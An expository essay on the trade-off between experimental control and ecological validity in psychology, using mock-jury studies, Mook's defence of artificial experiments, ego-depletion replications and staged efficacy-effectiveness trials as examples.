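# Experimental control versus ecological validity, and whether controlled findings are later checked in real conditions

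## What experimental control and ecological validity mean, and why they conflict

Psychologists run experiments that simplify a situation so they can find out what causes what. They vary one feature and see whether behaviour changes. Experimental control means holding the other influences constant, or balancing them through randomisation, so that the experimenter can attribute a difference in outcome to that feature. Ecological validity, as most psychologists now use the phrase, means how closely a study's materials, task and setting resemble the real situation of interest, and whether its results hold there. It is hard to have much of both, and psychologists have argued since the end of the nineteenth century about how much of one to give up for the other.

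### A jury of students

Research on juries illustrates the problem because the law often bars experiments on real jurors. Researchers mostly use mock juries instead, made up of people who read or watch a trial and give a verdict that nobody will carry out. In 1974 the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus gave participants written summaries of criminal trials. Some summaries contained a credible prosecution eyewitness and others a discredited one. Almost as many participants voted guilty with the discredited witness as with the credible one, and Loftus concluded that jurors believe eyewitnesses too readily. Other researchers then reported the opposite. Kennedy and Haygood (1992), in *The Discrediting Effect in Eyewitness Testimony*, ran three experiments with college students to find out which details of the summaries might explain the disagreement. These details included a judge's instructions about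 reasonable doubt and whether the witness stood by the testimony after it was attacked. Discrediting the witness strongly affected the verdicts in all three experiments.

This design is attractive because it isolates the effect of the witness. Every student reads about the same crime and the same defendant, and each is randomly assigned a witness, so the groups differ only by luck in their prejudices, intelligence and mood. If the verdicts then differ by more than luck would produce, the witness made the difference. Researchers still use this design. In *The Message or the Messenger* (2025), a study of expert witnesses based on a real murder case, all the mock jurors read the same summaries of testimony from eleven witnesses, and each was then randomly assigned one of five versions of the expert.

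Jury simulations leave out most other features of a real trial. *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations* (Bornstein, 1999) lists the usual criticisms. The mock jurors are often undergraduates, and they read a summary in a laboratory instead of watching people testify in a courtroom. Many never deliberate, and some rate the probability of guilt instead of voting. Their decisions also have no consequences because there is no real defendant.

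Researchers can recover some of this realism with more money and effort. *Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex?* (2025) seated mock jurors in groups of twelve in a university's practice courtroom, showed them a video of a reconstructed trial, and sent them to a separate room to try to reach a unanimous verdict, though nobody's liberty depended on the result. These gaps also matter outside psychology. *Juror characteristics on trial* (2023) reports that some policymakers and lawyers argue that mock-jury research, particularly research using written trial scenarios, should not influence decisions about whether to reform trials.

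### Four kinds of validity

Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, gave two of the main terms their standard definitions, both phrased as questions. Internal validity was defined by the question: "Did in fact the experimental treatments make a difference in this specific experimental instance?" They thought an experiment could not be interpreted without it. One of their examples of a study that lacked it took place in a classroom in 1940, where students' attitudes changed while they were reading Nazi propaganda. France fell during the same weeks, and Campbell and Stanley thought the news was more likely than the reading to have caused the change. Random assignment to summaries protects a mock-jury study from this mistake because any outside event reaches both groups alike.

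For external validity, they asked which other populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect extends to. For example, would older jurors respond to a discredited witness as the students did, and would anyone respond that way if the case were a fraud instead of a robbery?

A manipulation or measure has construct validity if it captures the concept it is meant to capture. The dispute over eyewitnesses was partly about this, since a witness who firmly repeats their testimony after a challenge may not count as discredited. Kominsky, Lucca and colleagues raise the same concern about studies of babies in *Simplicity and validity in infant research*. Researchers often use highly simplified animations to study what infants understand about causality or helpful behaviour. If an animation does not convey helpfulness to a baby, an experiment that uses it does not test the baby's understanding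 of helpfulness, however carefully it is controlled.

Ecological validity overlaps with external validity but is narrower. If a second laboratory repeats the eyewitness study with students at another university and gets the same result, the finding gains some external validity but no ecological validity, because the conditions are no closer to those of a courtroom. Kvavilashvili and Ellis, in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, find the difference between the two concepts so small that they question why psychologists revived the term "ecological validity" in the 1970s.

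### How the phrase changed its meaning

The term "ecological validity" originally meant something else. The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined it in the 1940s to describe a property of cues. A person looking at bananas can see their colour but cannot see their ripeness directly. If colour and ripeness are closely correlated among the bananas this person comes across, colour has high ecological validity as a cue to ripeness. A sticker on the skin has almost none, because ripe and unripe bananas carry stickers equally often. Brunswik's ecological validity is therefore the correlation between a cue and the thing it signals. It describes an environment and need not involve an experiment.

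*The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) traces how the meaning of "ecological validity" changed. Psychologists conflated the term with representative design, another of Brunswik's ideas, which holds that researchers should sample situations as they sample people. The rule behind representative design, according to Hammond's *Representative Design* (1998), is that results extend only to the kinds of circumstances the researcher has sampled. Martin Orne, who studied how participants respond to being in an experiment, applied the term "ecological validity" to experiments themselves. By the late 1970s the memory researcher Ulric Neisser was using it to say that laboratory tasks, such as learning lists of unrelated words, had little to do with remembering in daily life.

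Hammond, a follower of Brunswik, thought this was a real loss. Holleman and colleagues quote his objection that there is no such thing as a "real world", since those who appeal to it never say what properties it has. John Kihlstrom argues that both uses are legitimate, because the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment, according to a summary in the Association for Psychological Science's *New Content From Perspectives on Psychological Science*. The same idea applies to juries. Suppose confident witnesses are more often right in real trials, but an experimenter writes summaries in which confidence and accuracy are unrelated. Jurors who rely on confidence will appear to judge poorly in the experiment, even though the habit serves them well in court.

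The developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner offered a third sense in 1977, in which a study is ecologically valid to the extent that its participants experience the environment as having the properties the investigator assumes it has. By this definition, a laboratory study can be ecologically valid. An unfamiliar room suits a study of how children react to unfamiliar places, but it suits a study of how they behave at home much less well, because young children tend to be anxious in strange rooms and show less of their social skills. A mock-jury study fails this test if the experimenter assumes that students feel the weight of a verdict but the students think they are doing a reading exercise.

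### Saying what resembles what

Most psychologists use the looser meaning of ecological validity, resemblance to real life, which is easy to abuse. In the 1890s Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes and timed how long they took to find the latch. Wesley Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had simply called the boxes unnatural without identifying anything concretely wrong with them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes researchers still using ecological validity as a "checkbox" to approve their own work or a "cudgel" against other people's.

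Mark Schmuckler proposed in 2001 that critics should at least say which part of a study fails to resemble real life: the stimuli, the task or response, or the setting. Critics of the mock jury could use these categories to make their objections specific.

| Dimension | Student mock juror | Juror in a real trial |
|---|---|---|
| Stimuli | A short written summary | Witnesses in person, cross-examination, exhibits, often over days |
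| Task or response | A private verdict or a rating of guilt, with no effect on anyone | Deliberation with other jurors, then a verdict that binds a defendant |
| Setting | A laboratory, a classroom or a web page | A courtroom and a jury room |

Each row can matter on its own. *Intimate partner rape* (2026) cites research in which mock jurors blamed the victim less when they watched the trial on video than when they read about it. The table has no row for who the jurors are, which Schmuckler's dimensions leave to external validity. There is also no formula for combining the rows, so it isn't obvious whether a study with a very realistic courtroom but no deliberation is more or less realistic overall than one with lively deliberation in a seminar room.

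A task's resemblance to real life also does not guarantee that its results will hold there, and results can hold without it. Kvavilashvili and Ellis give an example of each. Researchers have studied how people remember to do things by asking participants to make a phone call or post a card at a set time during their normal week. This task is very lifelike, but the experimenter cannot tell who wrote a reminder on the calendar, or who remembered but didn't make the effort, so the results are weak evidence about memory in any setting.

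A finding made with artificial material can still hold in real conditions. In 1897 Adolf Jost had people learn lists of nonsense syllables. They read a list 24 times, either twice a day for twelve days or eight times a day for three days. Recall was three times better on the twelve-day schedule. Later researchers found that spacing out practice also helped in classrooms, with spelling lists, multiplication facts and statistics lectures, and in a post office where staff were learning to type postcodes. Kvavilashvili and Ellis say they know of relatively few such examples, which they attribute partly to memory researchers not trying to repeat their findings outside the laboratory.

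### Why control and realism pull apart

Holding a feature of the situation constant keeps it from confounding the results, but also prevents the experimenter from seeing whether the effect depends on that feature.

A mock-jury study shows how this happens. Wilson and Donnerstein (1977), in *Guilty or Not Guilty?*, led some participants to believe that their judgment would really decide what happened to the defendant, and told others that the study was simply about how juries decide. In one experiment they also varied how attractive the defendant's character was. Write the conviction rate as

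*a + bX + cZ + dXZ*

where *X* is 1 for an attractive character and 0 otherwise, and *Z* is 1 if the jurors believe the consequences are real and 0 if they do not. The effect of character is then *b + dZ*. An ordinary mock-jury study fixes *Z* at 0 and so measures *b*. A court has *Z* at 1, where the effect is *b + d*. Nothing in the ordinary study's data reveals the size of *d*.

Wilson and Donnerstein found that the defendant's character swayed judgments of guilt when the consequences were hypothetical, but not when participants thought they were real. A researcher who had run only the hypothetical version would have reported a result that was true of that study but misleading about juries. In all three experiments, participants who believed in the consequences also convicted more often. This increase is the term *c*, and alone it would not have distorted a comparison between two kinds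 of defendant, since it shifts both by the same amount. Other results were similar whether or not participants thought the consequences were real. Character affected the punishments that both groups recommended, and the defendant's looks affected neither group.

Statisticians call *c* a main effect and *d* an interaction. A condition like *Z*, which changes the size or direction of an effect, is a moderator. Campbell and Stanley use the difference between main effects and interactions to separate the two kinds of validity. They treat threats to internal validity as main effects, such as that of the fall of France, which a randomised control group controls for. Threats to external validity are interactions with the treatment, and a control group doesn't remove them because both groups share the moderating condition.

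The obvious remedy is to vary the moderator as well, as Wilson and Donnerstein did, but the number of conditions grows quickly. Bornstein lists six features on which mock juries differ from real ones. With two versions of each there are 64 combinations, and comparing a credible witness with a discredited one in all of them would take 128 groups of jurors. So researchers have to guess which features they can safely ignore. Campbell and Stanley give the example of orientation in the earth's magnetic field, which researchers studying teaching ignore but those studying iron bars should consider. Such guesses rest on past experience and on what Campbell and Stanley call the "stickiness" of nature, the assumption that the more similar two situations are, the more they tend to follow the same laws. Jury researchers do not have much experience to go on. Diamond (1997), in *Illuminations and Shadows*,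 found that the field still lacked the theories and data needed to determine when the costly, realistic features were crucial.

Giving up control also makes it harder to identify causes. Hammond and Lang (2015), who are critical of the standard laboratory experiment, describe the world outside it as full of variables that nobody can control, and these tend to change together. For example, studies of everyday remembering often found that people did better at recalling things freely than at recognising them, while laboratory studies usually found the reverse. Kvavilashvili and Ellis recount that Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith noticed other differences between the two kinds of study besides the setting. The everyday studies measured what share of a person's answers were right, while the laboratory studies measured how much of the material the person got back. People recalling freely could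 also leave out what they were unsure of, while recognition tests usually forced a choice. It took an artificial experiment to separate these factors. Koriat and Goldsmith varied them independently in a laboratory and got the everyday pattern there, which showed that the setting had not caused it.

Experimental control and realism do not always conflict. Campbell and Stanley describe internal and external validity as "frequently at odds", and they ask for as much similarity to the conditions of use as internal validity allows. Some realism can be added without losing control. For example, an experimenter can randomise people from a real jury pool as easily as undergraduates. When more realism would reduce control, researchers have to choose between them, and the choice depends partly on the study's purpose. *Jury Simulation Goals* (2014) recommends putting internal validity first when the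 aim is to build theory, and external and ecological validity first when the aim is to describe real juries or persuade policymakers to change them.

Psychologists have given three answers to the conflict. Some hold that realism is often unnecessary because many experiments are meant to test a theory rather than portray daily life. Others would first establish an effect under controlled conditions, then test it in realistic ones. Brunswik and his followers wanted realism from the start because an experiment that removes the natural environment may produce no findings worth applying to it.

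## The case that experiments need not resemble real life

In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments in a paper called *In Defense of External Invalidity*. Critics were complaining that psychologists used biased samples and artificial settings, so their results would not generalise to the real world. Mook replied that researchers often did not intend to generalise their results in this way. A study meant to predict how jurors will vote needs to resemble a court, but a test of a theory only needs a situation about which the theory makes a prediction, however artificial. If the prediction holds, researchers can apply the theory outside the laboratory without expecting to see the experimental result itself there.

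Mook listed several uses for such experiments. Researchers may want to know whether something can happen, regardless of whether it usually does. They may want to test a prediction about what ought to happen in the laboratory, or create conditions that have no counterpart in real life. They may also produce an effect under conditions that ought to prevent it, in which case the artificial setting makes the finding more impressive.

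### What the wire mothers tested

One of Mook's examples is Harlow's experiment on infant monkeys, reported in *Nature of Love* (1958). It tested a popular theory that infants come to love their mothers by learning to associate them with relief from the primary drives of hunger, thirst and pain. Harlow took infant monkeys from their mothers and gave them two dummies, one made of wire and wood and the other covered in foam rubber and soft terry cloth. The wire dummy held the milk bottle for some infants, and the cloth dummy held it for others, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Harlow's Classic Studies Revealed the Importance of Maternal Contact*.

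If affection comes from feeding, as the hunger-reduction theory holds, infant monkeys should attach themselves to whichever dummy feeds them. But Harlow's infants with a wire feeder spent most of their time clinging to a cloth dummy and went to the wire one for milk. Harlow concluded that the theory was wrong, not that wild monkeys would choose a cloth mother over a wire one, a choice they never face. Banaji and Crowder (1989) quote Mook's comment on this experiment with approval in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*.

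This reasoning works because the theory was general enough to cover even caged monkeys and cloth dummies, so one clear failure anywhere counted against it. A successful prediction would have been weaker evidence, since the same result might also have followed from other theories. Many people also conclude from the experiment that comforting touch matters for attachment in monkeys and perhaps in children. That claim goes well beyond the refutation, and it does need evidence from other settings.

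*External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), published a year before Mook's article, offers a related defence. It holds that whether a result generalises depends much more on the meaning participants give to the setting and to their own actions than on whether the setting looks realistic. Wilson and Donnerstein's jury experiments fit this view well. The important factor was whether participants believed their verdict had consequences, and a more convincing courtroom would not by itself have given them that belief.

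### The attack on everyday-memory research

Banaji and Crowder, memory researchers at Yale, took the defence further in response to Ulric Neisser's complaint that laboratory research had revealed little about remembering in daily life. In their view, a decade of research on everyday memory had produced no new principles. They thought its supporters had confused lifelike methods with general conclusions, when a study can have either without the other.

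Banaji and Crowder criticized a study of road accidents. The researcher interviewed drivers and witnesses, and found that those with stronger stereotypes about drivers recalled fewer physical details and said more about the people involved. Only 13 of 500 cases were usable. The researcher measured the stereotypes after the accident, so the accident may have shaped them, and could not know what each person had seen. In another study, a psychologist kept records during a 47-day cycling tour of Scandinavia. About three months later he asked his wife, who had come along, how often each of 27 kinds of event, such as posting a postcard, had happened. She did better than people who had not been on the trip and had to guess. Banaji and Crowder doubted that this added anything to what a simple laboratory experiment would have shown.

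They contrasted these with a highly artificial experiment by Alan Baddeley and colleagues, in which people repeated lists of words in order. People remembered fewer words if the words took longer to say, even when the words had the same number of letters, syllables and phonemes. Digits take longer to say in Welsh than in English, so two other researchers predicted that Welsh schoolchildren would do worse than English ones on the digit-repetition part of an IQ test, but no worse on the other parts. They tested this prediction in the field and found that it was correct.

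The Welsh case illustrates Mook's point well because the researchers applied the theory about speaking time to a new situation instead of looking for the original result there. But it is persuasive largely because someone checked whether the theory held in that situation. Banaji and Crowder accept that psychologists need to test laboratory principles "assiduously" in other contexts, though they object to starting there.

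Their boldest claim is that the more complex a phenomenon is, the more it needs control. If many causes operate at once, observing them together will not separate their effects. Real situations also differ greatly, so a finding from one uncontrolled setting may not hold in another. Early research on emotion and memory had trouble separating causes. Studies of real memories, such as those of a Christmas holiday, typically found that people remembered pleasant events better than unpleasant ones. Studies using material constructed in the laboratory typically found that people remembered both pleasant and unpleasant material better than neutral material. People may think about their happy memories more often, and the studies of real memories could not rule out this explanation.

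In 1991, *American Psychologist* printed a series of replies, including Endel Tulving's "Memory Research Is Not a Zero-Sum Game" and one by Stephen Ceci and Urie Bronfenbrenner. Ceci and Bronfenbrenner had earlier asked children to take cupcakes out of the oven after half an hour, either at home or in a laboratory. At home the children tended to check the clock often at first, seldom in the middle and often again near the end, which is an efficient way to keep track of time. This pattern was much less common in the laboratory, so a researcher who had studied only the laboratory group would have underestimated the children.

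The cupcake study points to a weakness in the argument from complexity. Complex phenomena probably involve more interactions between causes, like the one between the defendant's character and jurors' beliefs about the consequences, and an experiment that holds one of the causes constant will miss the interaction. But Ceci and Bronfenbrenner found their interaction through a controlled comparison of two settings, and Banaji and Crowder could fairly say that this is the method they defend.

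### Effects that can be made to occur

Mook wrote that a laboratory can reveal whether a phenomenon "can be made to occur". *On effects that do occur versus effects that can be made to occur* (2023) develops this into a distinction. An effect can be made to occur if researchers can produce it under some set of conditions, however unusual. It does occur if it plays a role in how people think and behave in real life, under conditions they meet reasonably often. A field study that shows an effect only in some very particular place may establish only that the effect can be made to occur.

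Some effects are worth knowing about even if the conditions that produce them are rare. Solomon Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines after his accomplices had all given an obviously wrong answer, and many participants went along with them. Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake. In his first published experiment, about two-thirds continued to the maximum. People hardly ever face either situation in daily life, but the results were informative because almost nobody had expected such mild pressure to work. Before Milgram, it was reasonable to believe that ordinary people would refuse, and one good demonstration was enough to undermine that belief. The experiment could not show how much of the obedience in Nazi Germany, which Milgram wanted to understand, had the same cause.

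Most laboratory effects are less surprising than these, so it matters more how often their conditions arise. In 2009 Song and Schwarz asked participants to rate the harmfulness of ten invented food additives from their names alone. Participants rated the five with hard-to-pronounce names as more harmful than the five with easy ones. Bahník and Vranka later got the same result with the same ten names, but the relationship disappeared when they used 50 new names generated by a standardised procedure. They also did not find it for the names of criminals, Syrian cities or Turkish beach resorts.

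*On effects that do occur versus effects that can be made to occur* lists nine features of the original study that the effect may have needed. For example, participants had never heard the names before, and their answers had no consequences. This combination may be common in life, or most people may never encounter it. The original hard names may also have happened to sound dangerous for some other reason, in which case being hard to pronounce was not the cause. So even the claim that something can happen depends on construct validity.

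### When theories and experiments shape each other

Harlow tested a theory about something outside the laboratory, infants' love for their mothers. Other theories begin as explanations of laboratory results. *Promises and Perils of Experimentation* (Lin, Werner and Inzlicht, 2021) calls the danger in this the mutual-internal-validity problem, which experimental economists have long recognised. Researchers produce a phenomenon in an experiment, build a theory to explain it, and use the theory to design further experiments. Each experiment may be internally valid, and the theory may fit all of them. But the theory may explain behaviour only in the laboratory, because researchers have fitted the theory and the experiments to each other.

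Research on ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for a while, followed most of these steps. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues seated participants in front of fresh chocolate chip cookies and a bowl of radishes. Participants who had to resist the cookies and eat radishes gave up much sooner on an impossible geometric puzzle than those who could eat the cookies. The researchers proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource.

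That theory determined the form of later experiments. Englert and Bertrams (2021) describe the typical design in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*. Participants do a first task that either does or does not require self-control, and then everyone does a second task that requires it. If the theory is right, the group that has already used self-control should do worse on the second task. The first task might involve watching a video while ignoring words on the screen, or writing an essay without using certain letters. *Challenges to Ego-Depletion Research Go beyond the Replication Crisis* points out that researchers had not independently validated various tasks of this kind as measures of self-control, and that some of the tasks had no use outside ego-depletion research.

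The results were impressive for a long time. A 2010 meta-analysis, cited in *The Benefits of Self-Set Goals*, found an average effect of *d* = 0.62, or a difference of 0.62 standard deviations between the two groups. *Past present future of ego depletion* reports about 600 supporting studies. But the theory was hard to refute with experiments like these, because it predicts depletion only if both tasks require self-control and draw on the same resource. A positive result seemed to support both the theory and the choice of tasks, but researchers could blame a negative result on the tasks alone.

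In 2016, laboratories on several continents ran the same test with 2,141 participants and found no depletion effect, according to the textbook chapter *Experiments*. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) replied in *Misguided Effort With Elusive Implications* that computer-based measures seem to relate poorly to self-control, and that purely cognitive tasks may be an ineffective way to study depletion. The first task involved responding to the letter *e*, and the two sides also disagreed about whether participants needed to form a habit beforehand so that breaking it would be demanding.

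Vohs and a large group of colleagues (2021) then ran another test at 36 sites with 3,531 participants and also found no evidence of the effect. Englert and Bertrams argue that this second test does not settle the matter either. *Is ego depletion real* (2018) had already judged the evidence inconclusive after several hundred published studies. Michael Inzlicht, who had specialised in ego depletion and contributed to the first multi-site test, wrote on his blog in 2016 that he no longer knew what was real. He later wrote about the mutual-internal-validity problem with Lin and Werner.

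Ego depletion is an imperfect example of the problem, because the multi-site tests also took place in laboratories. In a pure example, the effect would appear reliably in every laboratory and never outside. Here the laboratory effect itself is in doubt, and journals' preference for positive results may have made the early evidence look stronger than it was. The failed replications do not settle whether people have less self-control after a hard day. *Reproducibility in Psychological Science* argues that depletion is much more likely after a day of constant self-control than after a short, simple task. This may be right, but the supporting experiments provide little evidence for it because they mostly used short tasks.

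### Whether control and realism really conflict

*A New Way to Think About Internal and External Validity* (2022) calls the trade-off between the two validities false, at least in their more important senses, though both sides of this debate usually assume it. The article sorts the assumptions behind a study into theoretical, auxiliary, statistical and inferential ones. Auxiliary assumptions connect a theory's concepts to things researchers can do or observe, for example that eating radishes next to a plate of cookies uses up self-control. The article argues that internal and external validity rise or fall together when researchers emphasise the underlying theory.

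The history of ego depletion supports this. If researchers had stated and checked the assumption that their tasks required self-control, they would have known more about what caused the differences in the laboratory and had better reasons to expect similar differences elsewhere. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, likewise argue that researchers who neglect construct and external validity undermine their attempts to understand causes. Persson and Wallin (2012), in *Why internal validity is not prior to external validity*, reject the common view that internal validity comes first. One of their reasons concerns experimental artefacts. It is plausible because it is hard to recognise a result as an artefact without some idea of what happens outside the experiment.

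The mock jury is a harder test for the argument. A researcher who uses hypothetical verdicts can state the auxiliary assumption that real consequences would not change the effect of the defendant's character, so that other researchers know what to check. But estimating the interaction *d* still requires a study whose participants believe their verdicts have real consequences, which costs more and may be harder to control. The argument is therefore convincing for a research programme that tests its assumptions one after another, but a researcher with a fixed budget for a single study still has to choose between control and realism.

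### Which claims the defence covers

How much realism an experiment needs depends on what researchers want to claim from it. Lin and colleagues hold that experiments that test theories need not be externally valid, but that external validity matters when researchers want to document phenomena, develop theories or advise policymakers. Mook's defence therefore applies to claims that a general theory is false, that an effect is possible, or that a theory has passed a particular test, but not to claims about how common an effect is, as the food additives example illustrates.

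The argument also does not cover claims about how large an effect is in ordinary life. Experimenters usually pick the materials and tasks most likely to show an effect, which is sensible for testing whether the effect exists but tends to exaggerate its size. One example is research on stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when they are aware of a negative stereotype about their group's ability. *Unjustified generalization* describes many social-psychological experiments as existence proofs, which show that one thing can cause another under tightly controlled conditions. It reports that stereotype-threat effects appear smaller the more closely the studies resemble the high-stakes tests they are meant to represent. The laboratory experiments therefore cannot show how much of an actual gap in test scores is due to stereotype threat.

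Policy decisions require even more evidence. A school deciding whether to pay for a programme against stereotype threat needs to know how much it would improve scores in the school's own exams, and whether spending the money elsewhere would do more good. People often act on laboratory findings without such evidence. According to *Experiments*, Barack Obama reportedly avoided picking his own suits in the morning so as not to tire himself with small decisions. The ego depletion experiments had not tested whether this would improve anyone's later decisions at work.

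## The case for control first and realism later

Researchers can try to get both control and realism by taking them in turn. They first establish an effect in a simplified setting and then test it in conditions closer to real life, so no single study has to provide both. Methodologists in education, law and public health have all recommended some version of this sequence. The argument for it has four premises:

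1. Nobody can generalise an effect that no study has established.
2. Controlled studies establish effects more cheaply and more surely than realistic ones.
3. Researchers can therefore save realistic studies for the effects that pass a controlled test.
4. Researchers will carry out those realistic studies.

People who argue for starting with control accept that realism matters, and they justify postponing it by promising to add it later. Mook, by contrast, argued that many artificial experiments need no realistic counterpart because they only test a theory.

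### Where the sequence comes from

Researchers who put internal validity first usually cite Campbell and Stanley, who called it the "sine qua non" and wrote that nobody can completely answer the question of external validity. Creative Wisdom's *Threats to validity of Research Design* explains the second point by noting that a single counter-example weakens the claim that a finding holds generally, however many new cases agree with it.

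But Campbell and Stanley's ideal was a design strong in both internal and external validity, especially in research on teaching, where the results are meant for real classrooms. They did not recommend leaving realism out of early studies. They also expected successful experiments to need replication "at other times under other conditions" before becoming an established part of science. They urged patience because American educationists had taken up experiments with inflated hopes in the 1920s, and many had given up when the results proved tedious and equivocal.

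In 1997, Diamond advised jury researchers to apply this idea in two stages. As Bornstein describes it, "Stage One" research uses easy methods, such as student jurors and brief written trials. In "Stage Two", researchers repeat the research with real jurors or other adults from the community, and with videotaped trials. One reason for the second stage is that courts distrust unrealistic studies. For example, the US Supreme Court cited a lack of external validity when it discounted research on death qualification, the practice of excluding people from capital juries because they oppose the death penalty.

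Public health has the most detailed version of the control-first approach. Glasgow, Lichtenstein and Marcus (2003), in *Why Don’t We See More Translation of Health Promotion Research to Practice*, trace it to two papers from the 1980s. Brian Flay's 1986 paper distinguished efficacy trials, which test whether a programme does more good than harm under optimum conditions, from effectiveness trials, which test whether it does so under real-world conditions. Greenwald and Cullen's paper set out five successive phases of cancer-control research: developing a hypothesis, working out methods, running efficacy trials, running effectiveness trials in a population representative of the intended users, and trying the programme on a large scale in whole communities.

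Testing under controlled conditions first and realistic ones later was close to official policy in the United States. According to the National Academies' *Health and Behavior* (2001), the National Cancer Institute and the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute suggested this sequence in the early 1980s. By 2003 the cancer institute no longer emphasised it, but Glasgow and colleagues found that many researchers, reviewers and journal editors still used it to judge which studies were worth doing. In practice there is no sharp boundary between controlled and realistic trials, and *The 2 “Es” of Research* treats them as the ends of a continuum.

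### Whether an effect must be established first

It seems obvious that a study must establish an effect before anyone can generalise it. If the fall of France changed the attitudes of the students who were reading Nazi propaganda, the reading may have had no effect to extend to other classrooms. In 1982 the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach objected to giving internal validity priority. He argued that internal validity, as Campbell understood it, belongs only to claims about what happened once, to particular people, in conditions that the researcher has only partly described, and that such claims are of little use to people who have to make decisions.

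Suppose a tutoring programme raised reading scores in three schools last spring, and an education ministry wants to know what effect it would have in other schools next year, with other tutors. Last spring's result is useful to the ministry only if it helps predict that effect. A less controlled study of sixty schools might leave some doubt about the cause and still be more helpful.

In 1957, Cronbach urged psychologists to build a science of interactions between teaching methods and students' abilities, in which a method might help some students and hold others back. After years of studying these interactions, he had come to think that they could depend on further conditions, and those on still others, with no obvious end (*Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, Cronbach, 1975). If he was right, a result from one set of conditions may be of little use for predicting what happens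 under another.

Campbell later accepted part of this criticism. In 1986 he suggested renaming internal validity "local molar causal validity". "Local" limits the claim to the time and place of the study, and "molar" means that it concerns the whole treatment, without identifying which part worked. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) similarly describe most experiments as highly local, though researchers hope to generalize from them. Esterling and colleagues go further, arguing that without assumptions about external validity, researchers cannot even name the conditions that allow a cause to have its effect.

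A modest version of the premise survives these objections. If a programme had no effect in the schools that tried it, and an outside event only made it seem to work, the ministry has no reason to expect it to work elsewhere. But this does not mean that the first study should be artificial. Experimenters can randomise working schools or clinics, and randomisation protects internal validity there as well as in a laboratory. The case for starting in an artificial setting therefore depends on whether controlled studies really are cheaper and surer.

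### What the controlled stage saves

Controlled simulations are usually much cheaper than experiments in real settings. In jury research, Heuer and Penrod ran experiments in actual trials, varying whether jurors could take notes or ask questions. Bornstein praises this work but expects simulations to remain the norm, because experiments in real trials are enormously difficult to organise. Some could not be run in a real court at all. No judge would let a researcher replace a credible witness with a discredited one to see how the jury responded.

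It is easy to work out when testing in stages saves money. Let a controlled study cost *c* and a realistic one cost *C*, and suppose that a share *p* of the candidate effects pass the controlled test. Testing *n* candidates in stages costs *nc + npC*, while testing them all realistically from the start costs *nC*. Staging is therefore cheaper whenever

*p* < 1 − *c*/*C*.

If a realistic study costs ten times as much as a controlled one, staging saves money unless more than 90% of the candidates pass.

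Controlled studies are also easier to interpret. Glasgow and colleagues criticise the sequence but acknowledge that strict standardisation lets researchers attribute the result of an efficacy trial to the programme. An effectiveness trial that finds no benefit is more ambiguous, because the programme may not work, the staff may not have delivered it properly, or the participants may not have taken to it.

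In *Implementation Effectiveness Trial of a Social Influences Smoking Prevention Program Using Schools*, Flay, Hansen and colleagues (1987) reported a realistic trial of a programme that combined school lessons with television. They concluded that researchers needed efficacy trials, which are more controlled, to find out how much programming it would take to have a significant effect in the real world. Flay had proposed running controlled trials before realistic ones a year earlier, so he may have been inclined to see the problem this way.

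Realistic trials can also produce clear results. *Efficacy and effectiveness trials* (2007) describes two bullying prevention trials that had a varied population at several sites, a low-intensity programme tailored to participants, and highly variable delivery conditions. They produced robust results despite considerable noise.

The added certainty from a controlled study also applies only to the conditions it tested. Adding participants to a mock-jury experiment with hypothetical verdicts would not show how jurors decide when the consequences are real, so that has to be tested in the realistic stage.

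### Whether the controlled stage selects the right candidates

Leaving realistic studies until later makes sense only if the controlled studies identify which effects will hold in real conditions. Glasgow and colleagues think that in health promotion, controlled studies tend to select the wrong programmes, because the features that help a programme succeed in an efficacy trial differ from those it needs in ordinary use, and often conflict with them.

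| Feature | Typical efficacy trial | Typical effectiveness trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Motivated volunteers with few other health problems | A broad population, including people with other conditions |
| Staff | Researchers with expertise in the programme | Regular staff with many other duties |
| Setting | One clinic, or a few that are willing | Varied settings that commit their own resources |
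| Programme | Intensive, complex and uniform | Simpler, with delivery that varies |
| After the trial | The programme stops when the researchers leave | The setting may keep the programme going |

A demanding twelve-week course to help people stop smoking might do very well under the conditions in the middle column. In an ordinary clinic, few smokers may sign up for it and busy nurses may skip half the sessions. Glasgow and colleagues express this with a formula:

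*Impact = Reach × Efficacy × Implementation*

Reach is the share of the intended population that takes part, efficacy is how well the programme works for those who receive it, and implementation is how fully the staff deliver it.

In an invented example, a demanding course makes an extra 30% of participants stop smoking in an efficacy trial, but only 5% of smokers would join it, and ordinary staff would deliver half of it. Its impact is 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.0075, or 7.5 extra people stopping per 1,000 smokers. A brief advice programme makes only an extra 10% stop, but 40% of smokers would accept it and staff would deliver 80% of it. Its impact is 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.032, or 32 per 1,000. Researchers who relied on efficacy trials would choose the demanding course, although the brief programme would help about four times as many people. The calculation is crude because it assumes that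 efficacy stays the same when different people take part and that half a course brings half the benefit.

Researchers can also reject real effects at the controlled stage. In two experiments described by Bornstein, Halverson and colleagues played mock jurors an audiotape of a drink-driving trial and varied whether the judge believed that the defendant was guilty. The judges read out the same instructions in both conditions, so their belief could only come through in their manner. In the first experiment, in which 95% of the mock jurors were students, the judge's belief had no effect on the verdicts. The second experiment was almost identical but included adults from the community. There, the judge's belief influenced the verdicts when the jurors had the standard written instructions, but not when they had a clearer version.

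If the second result is right, researchers who applied the staged rule strictly would have dropped a real effect after the first experiment. Bornstein warns against making too much of the difference between the experiments, since the second had only 10 to 14 people in each group and nearly half of the students in the first were still at high school. The difference is also unusual, because most of the studies Bornstein reviewed found that students and other adults responded alike.

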